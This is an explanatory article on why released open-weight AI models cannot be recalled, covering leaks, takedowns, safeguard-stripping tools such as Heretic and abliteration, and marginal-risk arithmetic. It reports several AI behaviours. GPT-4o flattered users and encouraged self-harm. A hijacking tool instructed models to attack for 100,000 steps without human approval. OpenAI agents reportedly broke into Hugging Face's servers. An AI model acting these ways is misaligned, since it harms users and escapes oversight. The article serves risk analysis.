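# Irreversibility and Persistence of Released AI Capabilities in Risk Assessment

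## What it means that a released AI capability cannot be taken back

In the risk assessment of artificial intelligence (AI), a release or a harm is irreversible if returning to the earlier state is impossible or prohibitively expensive. Persistence is how long a released capability or a running program stays available and able to cause harm. The two ideas matter most for AI models that developers publish for anyone to download, and for malware that spreads between machines without an operator. A company can repair or switch off a faulty online service, but it can't do the same to a file that strangers have already downloaded, so risk assessors must settle many questions before publication that could otherwise wait.

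### Weights, and who holds them

The file contains the model's weights, the numbers that determine what output the model produces from an input such as a typed question. The developer sets these numbers by training, which means running the model on a vast number of examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, pointed out in its 2024 study of published models that altering finished weights takes far less money, skill and computing power than the original training. The usual method is fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training on new examples. Anyone who has the weights can therefore run the model and also turn it into something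 its developer never offered.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets other people use the model through a service, such as a chat application or a programming interface. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Many people call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some attach restrictive licences. The weights matter most for risk because anyone who has them can run and modify the model without the training data or code, and a licence restrains only those who respect it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose licence terms prohibited military use but whose models still drew allegations of Chinese military use.

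There are many levels of access between a model that only its developer can use and one that is fully public. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become downloadable, because the developer can then no longer update safety filters, watch for abuse, revoke a user's access or shut the system down. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which people download more than three million times a month,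 the company could have posted a corrected version and asked people to use it, but could not have forced them to switch.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later, but nobody can close a model once it is open. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes models itself, helped write the framework, so opponents of openness are not the only ones who make this point. One party can decide alone to open a model, but closing it again would require the consent of everyone who has a copy.

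The international scientific assessments treat irreversibility as a defining feature of open weights. In the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a group of 96 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that there was no way to do a "wholesale rollback" of all existing copies. The 2026 edition repeats that sentence under a heading that calls the sharing of weights irreversible. Both editions acknowledge that hosting platforms can hinder casual users by taking a model down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that the files and their risks both cross borders irreversibly, which gives states a shared interest in managing the risks.

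A recall is an attempt to remove all usable copies of something already distributed. It differs from a takedown, which removes a file from one platform, and from a fix, which offers holders a better version. A recall of model weights can fail for ordinary reasons, such as someone having rehosted the file or kept a copy on a drive.

### How weights get out

Models usually become available because their developers publish them, most often through a hosting platform such as Hugging Face. Mistral AI instead released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a protocol in which users pass files among themselves. The protocol, which NTIA describes as designed to evade control by any single party, has no central host that could have withdrawn the model, even on the first day.

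Weights also leak. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, reportedly reached the public before its official release. A model of that size fits on a USB stick, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, so one insider or careless recipient could easily leak it.

Theft is the remaining route, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no confirmed, publicly documented case was known as of December 2025. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Stolen weights would pose much the same risks as published ones, and perhaps worse, because a developer who plans to publish can prepare the model for release. But a thief may have good reason to keep the weights private, in which case the capability would not spread beyond the thief.

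Publishing a model that people want makes it almost certain that copies will spread. A developer can recall a closed model, but only while the developer's security holds. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes an open letter defending open weights, signed by 235 companies in July 2026, which warns that closed models are not inherently safe, because outsiders can breach them too. An assessor should include the risk of a breach but give it a probability below one.

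### What exactly is irreversible

People who call a release irreversible may mean that the spread of copies, the spread of know-how, the harm, or the precedent cannot be reversed. In practice, one of these can be irreversible when another is not, so an assessor who treats them as one will misjudge at least one of them.

Each download of a released model can become the source of more copies, and the copies soon stop being identical. Tse and colleagues note that a single person who strips out a model's safeguards can pass the result to many users, who then need no skill of their own. One common way of doing this is "abliteration", which removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face when searching for "abliterated". Withdrawing an original model would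 not remove its altered copies.

Deleting every copy of a released model would not erase what people had learned from it. People who work with a model's weights learn how to remove its safeguards and adapt it for an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious users can also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Capability can even spread without the weights, through distillation, which needs only one model's answers to train another. In September 2026 three US agencies warned that six China-based firms had run large distillation campaigns against the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). If the agencies are right, switching off a closed service would no longer take back all the capability it had released.

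The harm a release causes does not depend on whether the release can be reversed. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o, but it could not undo what the faulty version had already said to people at risk. A published model may be stored on a million drives and hurt nobody. Some harms persist as files. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Those images can circulate long after the models that produced them have fallen out of use. Other harms can be partly reversed. The owner of a damaged server can rebuild it from a backup but cannot make a stolen database secret again.

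Precedent is the least tangible of the four. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company may freely publish, after minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. The cautious company's restraint then achieves less, and the next developer can cite the published model as a precedent. Such norms can in principle change back, but the models whose release set them stay in circulation.

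Irreversibility preserves the benefits of a release as well as the harms, since no supplier can withdraw a model from a researcher or a hospital that runs its own copy. CBS News reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face had to analyse the attack with open-weight models, because the guardrails on leading closed models misclassified its requests as an attack and blocked them. Whether such uses outweigh the misuse is disputed. The signatories of the July letter hold that open models strengthen defence, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that he found the opposite at least as likely.

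### Risk compared with what is already out there

To judge how much worse a release makes things, an assessor must compare it with what existing models, tools and information already make possible. The risk the release adds is called marginal risk. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from the same kind of model with closed weights, and greater than the risk from less capable models and other technology, such as search engines. The risk must also come from future releases, beyond the open models people already have.

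Marginal risk can differ sharply between fields, so a finding of low marginal risk for one model in one field is very weak evidence about other models or fields. The *International AI Safety Report* reviews early studies in which people with internet access and a 2023 chatbot obtained information relevant to biological weapons about as often as people with internet access alone. It also cites several studies in which the open release of image generators led to a significant increase in sexual imagery of children and of non-consenting adults.

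Irreversibility matters to NTIA's last test because copies of a released model remain in circulation. Each release therefore joins the baseline against which assessors measure the next one, and recalls cannot lower that baseline. Suppose that ten releases in a row each raise the total risk by 5%, which might look tolerable each time. Together they raise it by about 63%. In 2025 the report's experts compared this to the frog in slowly heating water, and concluded that companies or regulators must set a tolerable level of total risk before marginal comparisons can guide them. They added that the total need not always rise, since better defences can keep the added risk low even as models improve. NTIA denies that the existence of one unsafe model makes it wise to distribute another.

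### Lasting by lying still and lasting by running

Released weights persist passively, in that they do nothing until someone runs them. If OpenAI withdrew gpt-oss-120b tomorrow, the copies would remain usable for as long as people kept the files and machines that could run them, and few would disappear just because time had passed. The danger could still fade if newer models made this one pointless to an attacker, or if defenders fixed the vulnerabilities it could find. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models require substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. An estimate of passive persistence therefore depends mostly on who holds a copy and could use it, what they could do with it that they could not do otherwise, and for how many years that will remain so.

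Active persistence belongs to programs that keep going by themselves, such as malware that copies itself. Once such a program is running, nobody has to decide again to use it. How long it lasts depends on how fast it reaches vulnerable machines and how fast their owners clean or close them. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an attack tool that partly fits this pattern. The tool searches the internet for AI models that their owners have left open to strangers and uses them to plan break-ins. In the summer of 2026, the security firm Symantec captured the tool's instructions with a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. The instructions direct the hijacked model to keep finding and infecting machines for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. The honeypot recorded these instructions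 but did not carry them out, so they are evidence of what the operators wanted, not of how well the tool works. Nothing in the account shows the tool copying itself.

The two forms of persistence also end differently. A recall of weights has to reach practically every copy, since one remaining holder can supply everyone else. An outbreak of self-copying malware can die out without anyone finding the last infected machine, as long as owners clean machines faster than the program infects new ones. The number of copies is therefore a poor guide to whether either will persist. An AI-driven worm, which is malware that copies itself and uses a language model to choose its attacks, could combine both forms of persistence by running on published weights. No provider could then cut off its access to the model by closing an account.

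### The questions an assessor must answer

The evidence tends to arrive on the wrong side of the decision. Most research on what models can do, NTIA observes, examines models that are already out, so proof that a developer should have held one back may appear only after its release. With a closed model the developer can act on such proof. With an open one, as Zhang argues, the burden falls on the work done beforehand. That work comes down to these questions, roughly in this order:

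1. Can anyone still undo the release, at what cost, and which of its consequences would remain if they did?
2. For how long would the release add to the risk that existing models and tools already pose?
3. How dangerous is the model in the hands of someone who has deliberately trained away its safeguards?
4. If a program built on it could spread by itself, would the outbreak die out, and how soon?
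5. What do weapons law, and the ethics behind it, demand where effects last beyond anyone's control?
6. Given the answers so far, should the developer publish the weights, wait, or give access only to some?
7. If the weights or the program are already out, what can still limit the harm?

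## Judging whether a release can be undone

Whether anyone can undo a release depends mainly on who holds the weights and whether the developer can find every copy. To judge how likely a recall is to work, an assessor can divide the range from a closed model to a fully public one into five levels.

| Level | Where the weights are | What a withdrawal would take |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | On servers the developer controls | The developer switches off the service |
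| Restricted | With named recipients who accepted terms | Every recipient deletes the files, and none has passed them on |
| Posted | On one public platform, before any stranger has downloaded them | The platform removes the page in time |
| Copied | With strangers whom the developer cannot list | Every holder deletes, willingly or under legal pressure |
| Mirrored | On several platforms and file-sharing networks, often in altered versions | Nobody has shown a way |

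The levels describe only the files, not the know-how or the harm. A model can drop several levels overnight. Meta, Microsoft, the software company Runway and the makers of the DeepNude app have each withdrawn a release, but none is known to have returned a model to a higher level.

### What takedowns removed and what they missed

Meta first released LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, at the restricted level. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered it on 24 February 2023 to researchers who requested access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. A week later, someone on the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Other users soon put copies on Hugging Face and the code-sharing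 site GitHub. CyberScoop found several torrents of the model and a request on Meta's own GitHub page to add a torrent link there.

Meta used copyright to try to remove copies of LLaMA. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, an agent for the company asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl. The agent had looked at a sample of its forks, which are copies made by other users, and believed that most or all of them infringed in the same way. GitHub therefore took down the entire network of 403 repositories, but the notice could not remove the torrents or the files on people's own drives. Meta could claim infringement because it had never given the public permission to share LLaMA. Many developers publish under licences that allow redistribution, so they have no such claim against the people who redistribute their models.

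Microsoft failed to undo the release of a language model even though it acted within hours. In April 2024 its researchers published WizardLM 2 and then deleted it because they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, they said in a statement that Android Authority reproduced. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft had presented WizardLM 2 as one of the most powerful open models so far, which gave people a reason to save it at once. A model from an unknown developer might go unnoticed for much longer. GitHub told NTIA that even for public material "the default state is obscurity", and that wide availability depends on how platforms and their users spread it.

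Runway took down its original page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator public since 2022, in August 2024, according to muhammad-mujtaba-ai's notice *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*. Some software that looked up its settings on that page stopped working for anyone without a saved copy. On 30 August, Hugging Face user dn6 advised that people with a saved copy could carry on as before and everyone else could point their software at another copy. The main file in one such copy, Comfy-Org's archive *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, has the same hash as Runway's. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so the match means that the archive holds exactly the file Runway withdrew.

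Many people kept using the model. A community page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, listed 3.77 million downloads of the main model in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. The figure can fall because Hugging Face counts only recent downloads. Downloads of a companion model for repainting parts of a picture fell much further, from 3.31 million to 476,000. These figures may overstate the number of people involved, since automated systems can fetch the same file repeatedly, but the model clearly remained in use. In August 2026, another user, flishh, was still offering a mirror in *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. Runway may never have meant to recall the model, but if it did, it managed to remove only the official address.

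The makers of DeepNude had more control over their release than most, because their program depended on a server. The app, launched in 2019, turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. After installation, it downloaded its trained model, 2.1 gigabytes in three files, from online storage. *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) reported that the makers shut the app down after an outcry in June and admitted that they had "greatly underestimated" demand. The storage also went offline, so new installations could no longer download the model from it. But The Register (2019) found that the copies on file-sharing networks included the model and worked without the server. Programmers were also taking the app apart, or studying how it worked and writing their own versions, and posting the results on GitHub.

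The Daily Dot reported that GitHub removed those new versions. It also quoted the makers, who predicted that some copies would surely circulate and said only that they did not want to be the ones selling it. In mid-July Poynter (2019) reported that the code was still available on a popular code-hosting site. It also described a 27-year-old woman in Singapore who had found a picture of herself on a sex forum, altered to show her naked. Poynter blamed the app, though its account does not establish whether the image was made before or after the shutdown. The withdrawal ended the makers' own part in the abuse and perhaps spared some women by making the app harder to find, but it did not take the app out of circulation.

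### Mirai, where the police caught the makers

The malware Mirai has a longer record than any of these models. It infects routers, cameras and other internet-connected devices, mostly by trying manufacturers' default passwords. Its operators join the infected devices into a botnet and use it to flood websites with traffic. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, three men built it in 2016 to attack Minecraft servers, then charged the servers' owners for protection. One of them published the source code around 1 October. Later that month, someone else used it against Dyn, a company whose systems help browsers find websites, and Twitter, Netflix and PayPal went down.

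The FBI traced the Mirai malware to its three makers within months. All three pleaded guilty and agreed to help investigators, about as much cooperation as anyone attempting a recall could hope for. Their cooperation had no effect on the published code, which unrelated groups were already adapting. Hackread's *Mirai Malware Evolves into Hundreds of Variants Driving Botnet Growth* cites a count of 116 branches from more than 21,000 samples.

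Individual botnets are much more fragile than the code. In *From Mirai to Gorilla*, Weyns, Ferrero and colleagues studied one that ran from autumn 2024 to summer 2025, which they call unusually long for a Mirai botnet. In March 2026, US authorities took down the servers that controlled several botnets, including Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai. Censys found that only 9% of Aisuru's reported control servers stayed active after that. Within four months, however, the number of reported servers had more than doubled from its level before the operation. Volunteers submit those reports, so Censys treats the figures as showing only the direction of change. Moobot, another descendant, was still active in August 2026 despite a court-authorised disruption in 2024, according to Censys' *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity*.

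Mirai is an imperfect guide to what will happen to model weights. Programmers can read and improve its source code, whereas someone who holds a model's weights can retrain them but can't easily see how they work. Censys also attributes Mirai's survival to a steady supply of badly secured devices. In July 2026 more than 500,000 machines were still running a web server program that its developers had discontinued in 2005. If owners replaced all such devices, Mirai's code would still be public but would have little left to attack. Published weights would be harder to make harmless in this way, because a general-purpose model has many uses and no single fix would block them all.

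### Altered copies in 2026

A recall would also have to reach the versions that other people have altered. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reported that models with their safeguards removed responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation when the *Financial Times* and the AI security company Alice tested them in May 2026. The *Financial Times* itself removed the safeguards from one model, Meta's Llama 3.3, in less than ten minutes, using a free tool called Heretic and no specialist hardware. The test showed that the models had stopped refusing, but not whether their answers would have given a criminal anything beyond what other sources offer (the marginal risk). Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it evaluates its own before launch.

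Heretic's author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that people had used his tool to make more than 3,500 altered models and downloaded those models 13 million times, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and he has an interest in his tool looking popular. The average is about 3,700 downloads per model, although a few models probably account for most of the total.

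Counts of models on Hugging Face give some independent support. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000 "abliterated" models there, compared with about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 for July, but it counts a wider set of labels, so comparing the two 2026 figures does not show whether the number grew. The tenfold rise since 2024 is too large to dismiss, even though people often list the same altered model several times in different formats.

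None of these numbers measures misuse. Developers cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers, and WXXI News found only anecdotes, including a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, points out that models without safeguards also help with security research and with catching criminals. Weidmann worries instead about unrestricted models that only the powerful can use, and someone who shares that view will see the failure of recalls as a protection.

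Altered copies are also harder to find than exact ones. A platform can search for duplicates of a withdrawn file by its hash, but any change to the weights, or even a harmless format conversion, produces a different hash. For example, Comfy-Org's archive also offers Stable Diffusion 1.5 in a second format, and a search for the hash of Runway's file would miss that copy.

Legal pressure may spread the copies to more places. If AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* is right, the Heretic project removed the altered Llama models from every repository it controlled after receiving a legal notice from Meta. It then opened a mirror on a German code platform and began looking for ways to keep its models available without relying on any one provider.

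### The arithmetic of recall

Suppose that 100 people hold a copy of a model, and that each of them, independently of the others, deletes it with a probability of 95%. That is a generous assumption about strangers. The probability that every copy disappears is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

If each holder of a released model independently has a 95% chance of deleting its copy, the chance that all copies are deleted is about 60% with 10 holders and practically zero with 1,000. A recall from a small group of vetted recipients therefore has a real chance of working. With 100 holders, each would need about a 99.3% chance of deleting its copy for the recall to have even odds.

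Real holders differ in how likely they are to delete their copies. If they act independently and the average probability stays at 95%, these differences lower the chance that everyone deletes. In the extreme case, 95 people are certain to delete and five are certain to refuse, so the chance is zero. Those who refuse may well include the people the developer most wants to stop.

Assuming that copies are removed independently can also make a release look harder to undo than it is. GitHub could remove all 403 of its LLaMA repositories with one decision. If each removal had required a separate decision with a 95% chance of success, the chance of removing all of them would have been about one in a billion. An assessor should therefore count the parties who can separately decide to keep a copy, not the pages where it appears. Three torrent users in different countries may be a greater obstacle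 than a thousand listings that one platform can remove together.

In the example with 100 holders, about five copies would survive on average, each of them enough to supply the other 95 people again.

### How far irreversibility is a matter of degree

People who think irreversibility is overrated can read the same example more hopefully. Going from 100 copies to five is a 95% reduction, and a developer can usually prevent some harm without eliminating every copy. They can also point out that hardware is expensive, most users depend on hosts, and old models fall out of use quickly.

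The hardware argument is strongest for the largest models. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the smallest LLaMA needs about 14 gigabytes of memory, the largest about 130, and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 about 810. Few people own machines that can run the last of these at a useful speed. NTIA notes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal requests to take them down more effective. These hardware needs constrain individuals but do little to stop a state or a company with its own machines, and they fall as people compress models into smaller formats. Individuals can also rent access to a model. SC Media reported in September 2026 that a company had begun to offer altered versions of large open models as a service, although authorities can find such a company's servers and customers.

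In May 2025, Civitai, a platform for sharing image models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people, which tested how much users depend on hosts. It went on to delete at least 50,000 of them. Users had warning and organised a rescue, but 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found just over 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, roughly a tenth. Others may have survived on private drives or elsewhere, so a tenth is a minimum. The uploaders gave the rescued models names such as "Test model", which made them harder to find by browsing. But the rescuers also built a separate website where anyone who knew a model's old name, link or hash could look up its new address, so the ban hindered people who were browsing far more than those looking for a particular model.

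Old models fall out of use. Between April and November 2025, recent downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell by 37%, and those of its companion model for repainting images fell by 86%. Comfy-Org describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as several major generations out of date and says it keeps a copy for purposes such as testing. But people usually give up an old image generator because a newer one is better, so the old file matters less while the capability is at least as widespread as before. Falling use lowers the risk only when the replacements are safer or harder to misuse.

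So the counterclaim is right that fewer people will use a model once it is withdrawn, but wrong if it means that a particular person can no longer get it. How much the reduction in users helps depends on the harm. Harassment with fake nudes grows with the number of people who have an easy tool. Many of them would not search file-sharing networks for it, so each obstacle may spare some victims. But some attacks need only one capable group. If that group saved the weights before the takedown, removing every public copy would not hinder it. If it did not, the takedown may delay it by some days while it searches, or may stop it if the model was obscure and nobody else kept a copy.

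An assessor can grade the same release separately for each kind of user. For casual users, Stable Diffusion 1.5 might have become slightly closer to withdrawn if Hugging Face had removed the mirrors along with the original page. For determined users, it has counted as mirrored for years. A developer about to publish a widely awaited model should grade it as mirrored from the first day, because WizardLM 2 was mirrored even though it was public for only a few hours.

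## Estimating how long a released model adds to risk

Copies of a released model stay the same unless someone alters them, but the danger they pose changes over time. It falls as defenders fix the weaknesses the model could exploit, and as better models give attackers less reason to use it. It rises as people build better software around the model, find new ways to tune it and get cheaper hardware to run it on. A test at release measures only the danger at that time, so an assessor also has to estimate how the danger will change.

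### Why the danger changes when the weights do not

Defences can improve quickly. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox after gaining access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Schneier (2026) writes in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos. Once Mozilla has fixed a flaw, an attacker with an older open model can no longer use it against people who have installed the update.

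Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the jump both to much more capable models and to Mozilla's staff becoming much better at steering them, running them at scale and filtering out false alarms. Attackers can also learn such techniques and apply them to weights they already have. In an experimental worm from Toronto, for instance, the surrounding software makes a small model more capable.

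More computing power also gets more out of the same weights. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured the length of hacking tasks that models complete half the time, in hours of work for a human expert. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, so the result is weak evidence of how much any particular open model would gain. But it shows that a test with a small token budget can miss most of what a model can do.

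Attackers can afford to use more tokens when a model is cheap to run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared prices in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, it would have cost about $46 with Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. An attacker could pay for about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, although each would probably get less far.

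Hardware limits also weaken with time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year earlier or less (*Open-weight models*). Because these models are newer and smaller, the finding shows that a capability becomes cheap to run, but not that the old weights become cheap to run. In September 2026 the blogger jyn judged that just about anyone with some savings could run one such model, GLM 5.3-flash, day and night.

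People share the copies they alter, so even holders who cannot retrain a model benefit from new tuning methods. Tse and colleagues account for changes in defenses by including society's resilience in their risk thresholds, so the same capability can be above the threshold in one year and below it in another.

### The marginal-risk calculation

The harm a release adds is the extra harm per month, summed over the months until an equivalent would have been available anyway:

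H = ∫₀ᴸ h(t) dt

h(t) is the rate of added harm at time t after the release, and L is the lead, or how much earlier the release makes the capability available. If the rate is constant, the total added harm is h × L. At 2 units of harm a month, a 4-month lead adds 8 units and a 36-month lead adds 72. The units can be anything an assessor can count or estimate, such as dollars stolen or expected deaths.

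The rate is rarely constant. The table shows how the same example changes if defences halve the rate every year or better tools double it every year.

| Lead | Constant rate | Rate halves yearly | Rate doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 units | 7 units | 9 units |
| 36 months | 72 units | 30 units | 242 units |

It makes sense to estimate the lead first, because its length determines how much the risk estimate depends on forecasting attack and defence. An assessor can get that forecast quite wrong and still reach nearly the right answer if the lead is short, but when the lead is long, the forecast matters more than anything measured at release.

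A released model's lead ends only when the same people can get an equivalent on similar terms. A closed model whose developer watches for abuse and bans offenders is a poor substitute for weights that a criminal can run in private, so the lead usually ends when another open-weight model reaches the same capability. The length of the lead depends heavily on who publishes the model. If a company published the best closed model, everyone would gain a capability that open models might otherwise have taken months to reach, whereas a company whose model only equals the best open ones might add no lead.

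Scores from Epoch AI illustrate the second case. Its Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model released on 1 December 2025, scores 146.5. Kimi K2.5, released eight weeks later by the rival Chinese company Moonshot, scores 148.2, so DeepSeek's lead on the index lasted at most eight weeks. The margins of error are wide enough that an earlier open model may already have been as capable, in which case there was no lead.

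The calculation omits any harm from the early release that continues after the equivalent arrives. Attackers who have had a capability for an extra year may by then have built tools and gained practice, so they may do more harm than they would have without the early release.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open model so far and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. This test is lenient because an open model needs to beat the older leader in only 5% of resampled versions of the data. When the researchers required the open model to have a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Their earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025,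 was three months.

AISI measured the lag only on hacking tasks. In July 2026 it found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI considers them weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

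Other estimates for cyber tasks are similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research put the lag at 5.7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The methods differ too much to show whether the lag has grown since July.

When the frontier moves fast, an open model can be only a few months behind the best closed models and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that on another index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the leading closed model scored 60. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Defenders with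 access to the best closed models may therefore have a larger advantage than "four months" suggests, though it would not last any longer.

An average can also mislead about any one capability. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI says its own figure may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which their developers cannot prepare for, and because leading companies don't always release their most capable models. Open models may also be less useful in practice than their benchmark scores suggest. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1,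 the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

None of these figures measures biological capability or harm, and AISI explicitly rules out inferences from its cyber results to other fields. The lag indicates when an open model reaches a given capability, so it can be used as an estimate of L when someone publishes a leading closed model. It does not measure how dangerous that capability is or how long it will remain dangerous.

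### Hazards that defenders can patch, and hazards they mostly cannot

Software makers can fix a flaw permanently, and the lag between closed and open-weight models gives them time to do so. AISI calls this preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed systems. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak help software makers use that time to find and fix flaws with advanced models before anyone can exploit them with open ones, and jyn credits the two programmes with a lot of good.

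But a fix protects only those who have installed it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw is. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users is the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an open model could exploit this gap. They gave GLM 5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and up to 48 hours for each attempt. The model built web pages that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

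The low price is partly misleading, because Ament and colleagues had first spent heavily on experiments and a realistic test environment, bringing the total above $100,000. They also spent around $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome, without success. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Both browsers now ship weekly updates, but an attacker who needs less than two days would still have time. The researchers do not say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

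Closed source code gives less protection than it used to. Anthropic tried Mythos Preview on 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. No open model is known to have done this, but given the lag between closed and open models, an assessor should not count on that remaining true.

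The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes opposing views on whether patching can keep up with attackers. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital cannot. They may both be right about different organisations, since a browser maker can update millions of machines in days, while a hospital may depend for years on equipment that nobody updates.

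So many critical vulnerabilities came to light in October 2026 that people began to call it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, because more people and resources are going into repairs. He also expects the rise in reported vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. The harm rate for software may therefore rise for a while before it falls, and an assessor who assumes a steady decline from the day of release will probably misjudge the first year.

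Biological hazards are different because the human body can't be updated like software. If a model helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, the same instructions would probably still work decades later. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order as one defense, and vaccines and better disease surveillance would also help. But these defenses take years to build and have to work against threats that may not have appeared yet.

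Suppose that a released capability creates a constant 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance that at least one catastrophe happens within 30 years is:

1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 14%

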